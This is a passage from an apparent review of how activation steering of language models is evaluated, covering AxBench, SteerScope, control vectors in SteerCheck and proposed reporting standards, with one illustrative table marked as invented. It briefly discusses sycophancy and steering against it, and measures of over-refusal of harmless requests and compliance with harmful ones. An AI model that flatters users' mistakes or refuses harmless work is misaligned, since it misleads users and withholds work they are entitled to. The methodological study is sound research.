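A model that guesses between two answers gives each a probability of about 0.5. A weak method that starts at 0.62 can therefore drop to 0.5 and still pass, because it retains 81 per cent of its starting value, while a strong method that drops from 0.80 to 0.62 retains 78 per cent and fails. The only pass was CAA in Gemma-7B, which fell from 0.58 to 0.48, so the steering had stopped working.

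Base64 caused the largest losses, with nearly all results between 0.46 and 0.51. Models of this size may be unable to read a question in Base64, in which case they would guess with or without steering. Ding and colleagues don't report how the unsteered models did under the disturbances, so readers can't tell whether the vector stopped working or the model couldn't understand the question. The more realistic tests have the same problem. When Ding and colleagues added a rule that conflicted with the behaviour, the probability of refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat under CAA fell from 0.77 to 0.63, but the rule might have lowered it just as much in the unsteered model.

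### SteerScope

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope to measure more side effects than AxBench and to compare methods at many steering strengths instead of one. It covers 19 activation steering methods and four baselines: two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full finetuning. They tested every method and baseline on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using AxBench's 500 concepts. Single-layer methods always steered layer 20.

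Of SteerScope's 15 metrics, one measures how strongly the text expresses the concept, from 0 to 2, and eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency
- accuracy on MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH (easy problems only) and TruthfulQA
- how often the model obeys checkable instructions, such as a word limit
- two measures of social bias
- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

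The remaining three test whether steering works in other languages, how much data a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide the loss on each metric by that metric's range, so that a fall of 0.2 in fluency, on a scale from 0 to 2, counts as 0.1. For metrics where lower is better, such as compliance with harmful requests, a rise counts as the loss. They then average the eleven results:

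composite side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

where each d is one metric's loss as a share of its range. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10 per cent of the range. Gains count as negative losses, so they offset harm elsewhere.

The main plot has concept expression on the horizontal axis and the composite on the vertical axis. Raising a steering method's coefficient generally increases both concept expression and damage, so its curve climbs to the right. Prompting has no coefficient, so it is a single point. A steering method would clearly beat prompting if any part of its curve lay to the right of that point and no higher.

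No activation steering method did so in either model. At the coefficient with the best AxBench score, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that train their intervention generally had better trade-offs than those that only average activations, such as DiffMean, or pick an existing feature.

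Side effects also tended to grow when Yang and colleagues gave the smaller model its instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, most made the model express the concept about as strongly as in English, but 11 reduced relevance more and nine reduced fluency more. DiffMean kept nearly all of its effect on the concept but less than half of its gain in AxBench's overall score. An evaluation that checked only whether the concept still appeared would have missed these larger side effects.

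### Winning on AxBench's score and losing the advantage

The results for A-PSR and prompting on the same 50 concepts show that the two benchmarks can favour different methods. Each figure is the change in score from the unsteered model, and all scores are on scales from 0 to 2.

| Model and method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
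| 2B, A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| 9B, A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |

A-PSR loses more relevance and fluency than prompting in both models but scores higher overall. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so a good answer that leaves out the concept scores 0, while a fluent one with an awkward mention and half the relevance scores 1.2. A method that gets the concept into more answers can therefore score higher despite losing some relevance.

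AxBench also leaves out the other nine side effects. If these 50 concepts are typical, relevance and fluency account for only about 0.03 of A-PSR's composite of 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.01 of its 0.12 in the larger one. The rest comes from those nine side effects, where A-PSR's average loss would be about 10 per cent of the range in the smaller model and 13 per cent in the larger.

The composite doesn't show where those losses fall. A value of 0.12 could mean that all eleven metrics got worse by 12 per cent of their range, or that two got worse by 66 per cent and the others didn't change. In the second case, the model might be useless to someone who needs those two abilities but still good for someone who doesn't. Yang and colleagues also plotted each metric separately and found that the ranking of methods varied between metrics, particularly in the smaller model.

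### Shortcuts in the benchmarks themselves

#### Coefficients

SteerScope picks one coefficient per method by its average AxBench score on the full evaluation set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic, but the set is large enough to keep the bias small. With ten outputs for each of 500 concepts and a standard deviation of 0.8 between outputs, the best of 14 equally good coefficients would score about 0.02 points too high. Even if all ten outputs for a concept always got the same score, the bias would be only about 0.06 points.

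Any such luck also favours steering over prompting, so it can't explain why no steering method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. The main plot avoids the issue by showing results at every coefficient up to the one with the strongest effect. The selection matters more for A-PSR's lead on the overall score, since that lead is only about 0.10 in the smaller model.

Using the same coefficient for every concept may understate what steering can do, because some concepts probably need a larger coefficient than others. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* found that tuning its method's settings separately for each concept raised its AxBench score by 0.14 to 0.19 points.

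#### The judge and the shared design

AxBench and SteerScope use the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, with the same instructions. In a small human study of steered text for AxBench, the judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, about as well as people's correlated with one another (0.57). This is some reason to trust the average rating, but it doesn't show whether the judge is equally strict with every method.

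If the judge overrates forced mentions of a concept, it will do so in both benchmarks. The benchmarks also share a concept list and the template for writing prompts, so their agreement that prompting beats most steering methods is less independent than it looks. SteerScope's side-effect scores depend much less on this judge. Seven of the eleven side effects have fixed scoring rules, and another model judges the two that involve harmful and harmless requests.

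#### The weights

Weighting every metric equally favours the concerns that have more metrics. Social bias and responses to harmful or harmless requests have two each, so together they make up four elevenths of the composite, while mathematics makes up one eleventh.

Some of these metrics can improve when a model breaks. A model that answers at random shows little consistent bias, and gibberish in reply to a harmful request will probably count as safe. The composite would subtract these apparent gains from the losses elsewhere, which could make a badly damaged model look better than it is.

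Yang and colleagues tested a million random sets of weights. When all combinations were equally likely, no method beat prompting on both axes in the vast majority of draws, more than 99.8 per cent for each model. When the draws favoured combinations that put most of the weight on a few metrics, that share fell to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger. The result is therefore robust for people who care about a broad range of abilities, but someone who cares about only one or two might find a method that beats prompting.

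This result is also weaker than the claim that prompting is best. A-PSR has a stronger effect than the main prompting baseline, so prompting doesn't beat it on both effect strength and side effects either. The choice between them depends on how much damage a user will accept for a stronger effect, and no set of weights for the side effects can determine that.

#### The models and the competitors

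AxBench and SteerScope use only Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, so neither shows how the methods compare in much larger or newer models. In AxBench, prompting improved from about 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while ReFT-r1 got slightly worse. If that trend continued, prompting's lead over methods like ReFT-r1 would widen. But in SteerScope, A-PSR improved with size about as much as prompting did, so two models are too few to tell whether prompting's lead generally grows with size.

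Benchmark authors can also have a stake in the results. Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1, the best of the methods they classed as steering, but they reported that it lost to prompting, which makes bias in its favour less of a worry. Once the concepts and the judge's instructions are public, inventors can also try many versions of a method and publish the one that scores best on them. Splitting the test instructions in half, as AxBench does, doesn't prevent this, because inventors choose the version before the final run.

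### Adjustable strength

Yang and colleagues still see a use for activation steering because its coefficient lets a user choose the strength of the effect and reach stronger effects than their main prompting baseline. This is an advantage in the smaller model, where A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.31 points on the 50 concepts, compared with 0.96 and 0.77 for the two kinds of prompt.

The advantage is less clear in the larger model. A fixed instruction to mention the concept even if it made no sense raised concept expression by 1.45 points, slightly more than A-PSR's 1.41. It reduced relevance more (by 0.51 against 0.20) but did not reduce fluency. Prompts can therefore also trade relevance for a stronger effect, and changing their wording is roughly like changing a coefficient. SteerScope tries only two wordings, compared with 14 coefficients for most steering methods.

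Steering allows finer control than prompting, including weaker effects than a prompt would produce. At low positive coefficients, several methods also slightly improved the smaller model's other abilities, as measured by MMLU accuracy. Reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain depended on the steering direction. To test whether this finer control is worth having, researchers could write prompts ranging from a gentle hint to a blunt order and plot their results as a curve alongside those of the steering methods.

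## Proposed reporting standards, their cost and their limits

A shared benchmark settles many choices in advance, but researchers who run their own evaluations still decide what to report. Wehner and colleagues found that only 35 per cent of the papers they surveyed reported how steering changed the model's capabilities. As a result, they list 25 comparisons with prompting on how well each method controls the behaviour, but only seven on how well it preserves capabilities. The 35 per cent figure covers papers up to early 2025 and only one of the four shortcuts.

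### What researchers have asked for

Most proposals share the same basic requirements. Pres and colleagues call for evaluations with four properties, including realistic tasks and a comparison with the unsteered model. Wehner and colleagues also ask authors to report capability changes, the spread of results and the behaviours they failed to steer, and to test on prompts unlike the training data. Other researchers who have re-tested steering methods suggest checking for damage with small versions of popular benchmarks and perplexity on high-quality text, which take little compute. Ding and colleagues want evaluations to reflect deployment conditions instead of clean prompts.

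Authors can follow this advice and still miss its purpose. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) cites the recommendation to report variance and gives the standard deviation of its scores across random seeds. This measures how much the scores vary by chance when the experiment is repeated, but it doesn't show how many prompts steering backfires on, which the recommendation was meant to reveal.

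### SteerCheck and control directions

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) make the most detailed proposal, on control directions, in *SteerCheck*. Their procedure tests whether an effect comes from the intended concept or from disturbing the model in general. They applied it mainly to a CAA vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, and wrote down their tests and pass marks before seeing the results.

Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so Luo and colleagues match the controls to the steering vector by their effect on unrelated prompts. Raj adopted this idea for some controls. Luo's team adjusts each coefficient until the average KL divergence over 16 tokens is between 0.09 and 0.11. For small coefficients, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the coefficient, so if a coefficient of 1 gives 0.025, a coefficient of 2 gives about 0.1.

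The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the unrelated prompts and the target divergence before testing any vector. Otherwise the comparison may be between a strong disturbance and a weak one.
2. Set every coefficient using only those prompts, for the steering vector and the controls alike. This prevents researchers from tuning the coefficient to the behaviour.
3. Record the cosine similarity between each control and the steering vector, and plot the effect against it. If the curve is flat near the steering vector, rather different vectors work almost as well.
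4. If the controls come from the same examples as the steering vector, report how much they still resemble it.
5. Report the change in score, the comparison with controls, the effect of the reversed vector and the change in right answers separately for each model. This stops a gain on one measure from passing as a gain on all of them.
6. Before reporting a failure, run the same test on vectors of known quality. If it misses good ones, the failure is weak evidence.

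Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are for papers that claim success, and steps 4 and 6 for papers that claim failure.

The sixth step exposed a weakness in one version of their own test. They built vectors with a known cosine similarity to the direction that raises the behaviour score fastest. This version detected a similarity of 0.20 but missed 0.15. The CAA vector they were studying had a similarity of 0.154, so this version could easily miss an equally good vector.

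#### Why random vectors are a weak control

The cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed vector in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B. Random vectors are therefore almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, so outperforming them shows only that the steering vector works better than unrelated directions.

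Results from Luo and colleagues suggest that beating random vectors is a weak test. At the same divergence, vectors with a similarity of about 0.3 to the CAA vector produced 73 per cent of its effect, and those with a similarity of about 0.7 produced 91 per cent. Most of these would also have beaten the random controls. Beating random vectors therefore supports the claim that direction matters, but not the claim that a paper has found the only direction for the concept.

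Random vectors can also change a model's behaviour. In this test, they produced 26.5 per cent of the CAA vector's effect on average, whereas in Raj's study their average effect was close to zero. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered stories towards or away from social events, used a single random vector that lowered the social measure by 6.6 percentage points. Steering away from social events lowered it by 24.4 points, 17.8 more than the random vector did. If the only comparison had been with the unsteered model, the full drop would have been attributed to the steering vector, although the random vector produced a drop over a quarter as large. The paper acknowledges that one random vector can't represent random vectors in general.

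#### Why shuffled labels are an imperfect one

A stricter control keeps the training examples but removes their meaning. For each pair, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which answer counts as showing the behaviour:

v_control = (1/N) Σ εᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i and εᵢ is randomly 1 or −1. The intended concept should average out.

Rescaling the shuffled vector to the strength of the steering vector causes a problem. If every pair gave exactly the same difference d, any combination of signs would give a multiple of d, and rescaling would turn it into either the steering vector or its reverse. Real differences vary, but the more they agree, the more the shuffled vectors will resemble the steering vector or its reverse. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because it shrinks the part of the control that resembles the steering vector at the same rate as the rest.

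The table gives results for three kinds of control, with 320 vectors of each. The CAA vector raised the difference between the two answers' raw scores by 4.23.

| Control | Standard deviation of similarity to CAA | Similarity of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Larger effect than CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random mix of the eight main directions of variation in activations | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
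| Shuffled labels | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

All four shuffled vectors that beat CAA had a similarity to it above 0.8. They were nearly copies of it, so their success is hardly evidence against it. But the p-value counts them:

p = (1 + 4) / (1 + 320) = 0.016

The limit was 0.01, so the CAA vector failed. Luo and colleagues still count this as a failure because the resemblance doesn't invalidate the test, though it does limit what a failure shows. They ask authors who use this control to publish the similarities, which takes no extra runs of the model.

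Braun and colleagues found that behaviours steer most reliably when their activation differences agree, but shuffled labels are the poorest control for those same behaviours. The resemblance may also explain why CAA beat shuffled labels less consistently than random vectors in Raj's study, which flipped the labels in the same way. However, Luo and colleagues measured the resemblance only in two related series of Qwen models.

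Shuffling labels can also introduce unintended differences in the data. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports that its shuffled training data connected many more pairs of answer options than the original data did. It also uses random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations. These test whether any typical direction would produce the effect, while shuffled labels test whether the procedure for building the vector would produce it without the concept. Using both controls can distinguish these explanations.

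#### Mixed results

Luo and colleagues required the vector to beat every kind of control on both its average effect and its seventh-lowest result out of 128 questions. The average beat two of the three kinds of control. The seventh-lowest result beat none, though they don't know how often a good vector would pass that part of the test. Reversing the vector did reverse the effect, to −3.90, so the vector clearly had some effect.

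To show that a vector can pass, they also tested one that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed in both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. Slightly relaxing the assumption behind the shuffled-label test made all three passes doubtful.

Their most useful test for ordinary papers is much simpler. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. Steering against sycophancy raised the score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, so a paper that tested only mistaken users would have reported four successes. But in three of the four, steering lowered the score when the user was right. The vector seems to have made the models disagree with users in general rather than correct their mistakes.

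#### The judge that failed

Three people rated 1,368 short answers from this test. According to their ratings, the steering vector raised DeepSeek's share of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points. In Qwen the share rose by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Luo and colleagues also compared an LLM judge, Gemma-3-27B, with these ratings. They used macro-F1, which scores how well a judge identifies each category and averages those scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones. As with kappa, a judge scores poorly by always choosing the most common label. For example, a judge that called every answer correct would agree with people 83 per cent of the time but score only about 0.23 on the four categories of truthfulness. Gemma scored 0.405 on those categories and 0.562 overall, below the pass mark of 0.80.

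The three raters were almost unanimous, so disagreement among people can't explain this failure. Luo and colleagues therefore treated 246,528 labels from the judge as exploratory. If they had first checked the judge on a few hundred answers, they would have found the problem before collecting the rest. Their check also provides little evidence about broken text, because people rated all but one of the answers as coherent.

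### A combined checklist

No single proposal covers all four shortcuts. Raj's study comes closest in practice, but it has no human check of its judge. The next table combines the proposals and gives rough costs for one model and one behaviour. None of the works above proposes the items marked "proposed here" in that form.

| Item | Shortcut it blocks | Source | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results at every coefficient, with the relative dose | Choosing the coefficient after seeing the results | Yang and colleagues for the sweep, Raj for the dose | 5 coefficients on 200 prompts: 1,000 outputs |
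| Layer and coefficient chosen on separate data | Choosing them after seeing the results | Raj | 15 settings on 100 prompts: 1,500 outputs |
| Operating point frozen before the final test | Choosing it after seeing the results | Raj; Luo and colleagues | No extra runs |
| Capability tests at that operating point, with confidence intervals | Unmeasured losses | Raj; Wehner and colleagues for reporting losses | 1,500 multiple-choice questions at 5 coefficients and 300 maths problems at 2: 8,100 answers |
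| Judge checked by people, on degraded text too | Unvalidated judge | Luo and colleagues for the three raters; a separate sample of degraded text is proposed here | 200 outputs, 3 raters: 600 ratings, or 10 hours at a minute each |
| Examples drawn at random, with all their outputs | Selected examples | Proposed here; Wehner and colleagues ask for failures | No extra runs |
| Control directions matched on unrelated prompts | An unvalidated judge, in part, because garbled control text earns the same undeserved credit | Luo and colleagues; Raj | 20 vectors on 200 prompts: 4,000 outputs, plus short runs to match them |

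The multiple-choice questions cover every coefficient because they take little compute and show where damage begins. Herbster and colleagues present their results this way, with bars for each coefficient and the chosen one marked, so readers can see whether scores are stable around the chosen coefficient or collapse just beyond it.

### What a complete result could look like

The next table gives invented results for a vector meant to make a model's answers more formal, tested on 200 prompts. The authors used 100 other prompts to choose the layer and coefficient with the largest gain that left at least 90 per cent of answers coherent. They fixed α = 1 before running the final test. The ± figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

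| Measure | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (frozen) | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative dose | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Formality (0–100) | 41 | 47 | 59 | 68 | 63 |
| Gain in formality | – | 6 ± 3 | 18 ± 4 | 27 ± 4 | 22 ± 5 |
| Prompts moved the wrong way | – | 31% | 21% | 19% | 29% |
| Amount by which the judge overstates the gain, compared with people | – | 1 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
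| Coherent answers | 97% | 97% | 95% | 82% | 54% |
| Change in multiple-choice accuracy (points) | – | −0.1 ± 0.8 | −0.9 ± 1.2 | −3.4 ± 1.6 | −9.8 ± 2.2 |
| Change in maths accuracy (points) | – | – | −4.0 ± 3.9 | – | – |
| Change in perplexity on ordinary text | – | +1% | +4% | +12% | +41% |
| Gain from 20 control vectors, lowest to highest | – | – | −3 to 5 | – | – |

The paper would also print ten randomly drawn prompts with the answers at all five coefficients.

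At the frozen setting, steering raises formality by 18 points, although the judge probably overstates this gain by about 2 points. Steering has the opposite effect on a fifth of prompts. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changes, but maths accuracy probably falls. The full table therefore supports a more modest claim than a headline gain of 27 points. The human ratings matter most at α = 2, where more than half of the apparent gain is judge error.

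### Objections

#### The cost for small groups

The hypothetical evaluation needs 6,500 written answers, 8,100 answers to capability questions and 600 human ratings. That is a lot for a student with one graphics card, and a group testing ten behaviours would need several times as many. More ambitious tests need far more outputs. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) mapped how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others, which took about 128,000 outputs per model, each scored on all 67 behaviours, or about 8.6 million scores per model.

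The items that do most to prevent overstatement add little work. Freezing the operating point and drawing examples at random add none, and separate data mainly requires dividing the prompts differently. Controls require the most generated text, and the number needed depends on how strong the paper's claim is. A vector that beats all 20 controls has a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05. Luo and colleagues needed about 300 controls of each kind to pass at the 0.01 level against three kinds. Most papers can use 20 and describe the comparison as a rough check, as Raj does.

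Researchers can also run slow tests on a sample. Yang and colleagues ran the slower benchmarks on 50 of their 500 concepts and released their code, so others need not rebuild the tests. The more efficient layer search by Hundia and colleagues reduces the other large demand on computing time. Human ratings are harder to cut, since a small sample may contain very little broken text. Researchers can solve this without adding ratings by choosing some outputs from the highest coefficients, as long as they report agreement on those outputs separately.

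#### Exploratory work

Researchers often try a vector to see whether an idea is worth pursuing. Requiring a frozen operating point and three raters at that stage would slow them down and might discourage them from publishing odd but interesting results.

The checklist should depend on what a paper claims. One fully described example is enough to show that steering can change a behaviour. A causal claim also requires control directions. A paper that claims reliability should test on separate data, with steering settings fixed in advance, and show randomly chosen examples. If it scores free text, it should also check the judge's accuracy. A paper that claims to beat prompting or finetuning should do all of this, add capability tests, and compare the methods at equal coherence or under the same limit on capability loss.

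Exploratory findings can also appear beside stricter tests if authors label them. Luo and colleagues report that they discovered the resemblance between shuffled vectors and the original only after their planned tests. They also found that their scoring code had wrongly pooled prompts where the user was mistaken with prompts where the user was correct. They fixed the code after seeing the outputs, disclosed the change and kept the earlier reports. The written plan didn't prevent the error, but readers could use it to see what had changed.

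#### False assurance from a few benchmarks

A list of passed tests can make a steered model look safer than it is. Raj's interventions lowered scores on maths problems by about 10 points, at settings chosen to protect three other benchmarks. A standard set of tests might make this problem worse if authors tune their methods to pass those tests and stop looking for other damage.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a failure that unrelated benchmarks can't detect. Their small Llama model had to decide whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it, and it never answered "contradiction". Steering it only on the contradictory items raised accuracy on them from 0 to 100 per cent, with no apparent side effects. But when they applied the same vector to 500 items where the statement did follow,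 accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent because the model now answered "contradiction" to most of them. The vector had changed the model's preferred label instead of repairing its reasoning. A trivia benchmark would not have detected this because its answers don't use those labels.

Shuffled labels failed as a control here too, because a vector built from them also scored 100 per cent on the contradictory items. Random vectors changed nothing. Yuan and Vlachos recommend testing every vector on related tasks that use the same answers and that the model already does well. They also suggest comparing each vector with simply raising the probability of the desired label. Both tests take little compute, and their audit of 500 items gave almost the same result on five samples.

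However, their diagnosis may depend on the coefficient. They used 1.5, but in their sweep they report perfect accuracy on the original benchmark for coefficients from 0.25 to 1 and a collapse only from 1.5 upward. Yet they write that no coefficient fixes the contradictions without harming the other answers. If the reported figures are right, a lower coefficient might have passed.

The best reply to the objection is to state capability claims narrowly. Readers can check that "accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 3 points", but not that "steering preserves capabilities". Authors should also include at least one long task that played no part in choosing the settings, and one task close to the steered behaviour. A high relative dose is a reason to test more widely, even if the usual benchmarks look fine. In Raj's study, the relative dose had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the damage to language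 modelling, which the selection rule didn't limit.

#### Strict limits that fail by chance

Confidence intervals protect against lucky passes, but they also make harmless settings fail. The harmless setting in the earlier example switches 5 per cent of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark. To pass a 1-point limit, the steered model has to score at least 0.13 points higher than it did without steering, which will happen about 41 per cent of the time. If the errors on different benchmarks are independent, the setting will pass three such benchmarks only about 7 per cent of the time.

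Passing all three 90 per cent of the time would take about 7,000 questions per benchmark with a 1-point limit, or about 800 with a 3-point limit. Few small groups have the resources to support a 1-point claim, and many benchmarks don't have enough questions.

Using only the measured loss, without the interval, would be worse. A setting whose true loss is 1.5 points would then pass a 1-point limit on one benchmark about 19 per cent of the time, and authors who try many settings would tend to find one that passed.

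The standard should allow three verdicts. A setting passes if its interval lies entirely within the limit, fails if the interval lies entirely beyond it, and is undecided if the interval crosses it. Many of the failures at Raj's 1-point limit may be undecided by this rule. Authors with an undecided result can test on more questions or claim a looser limit, but they shouldn't switch to another coefficient and test it on the same questions.
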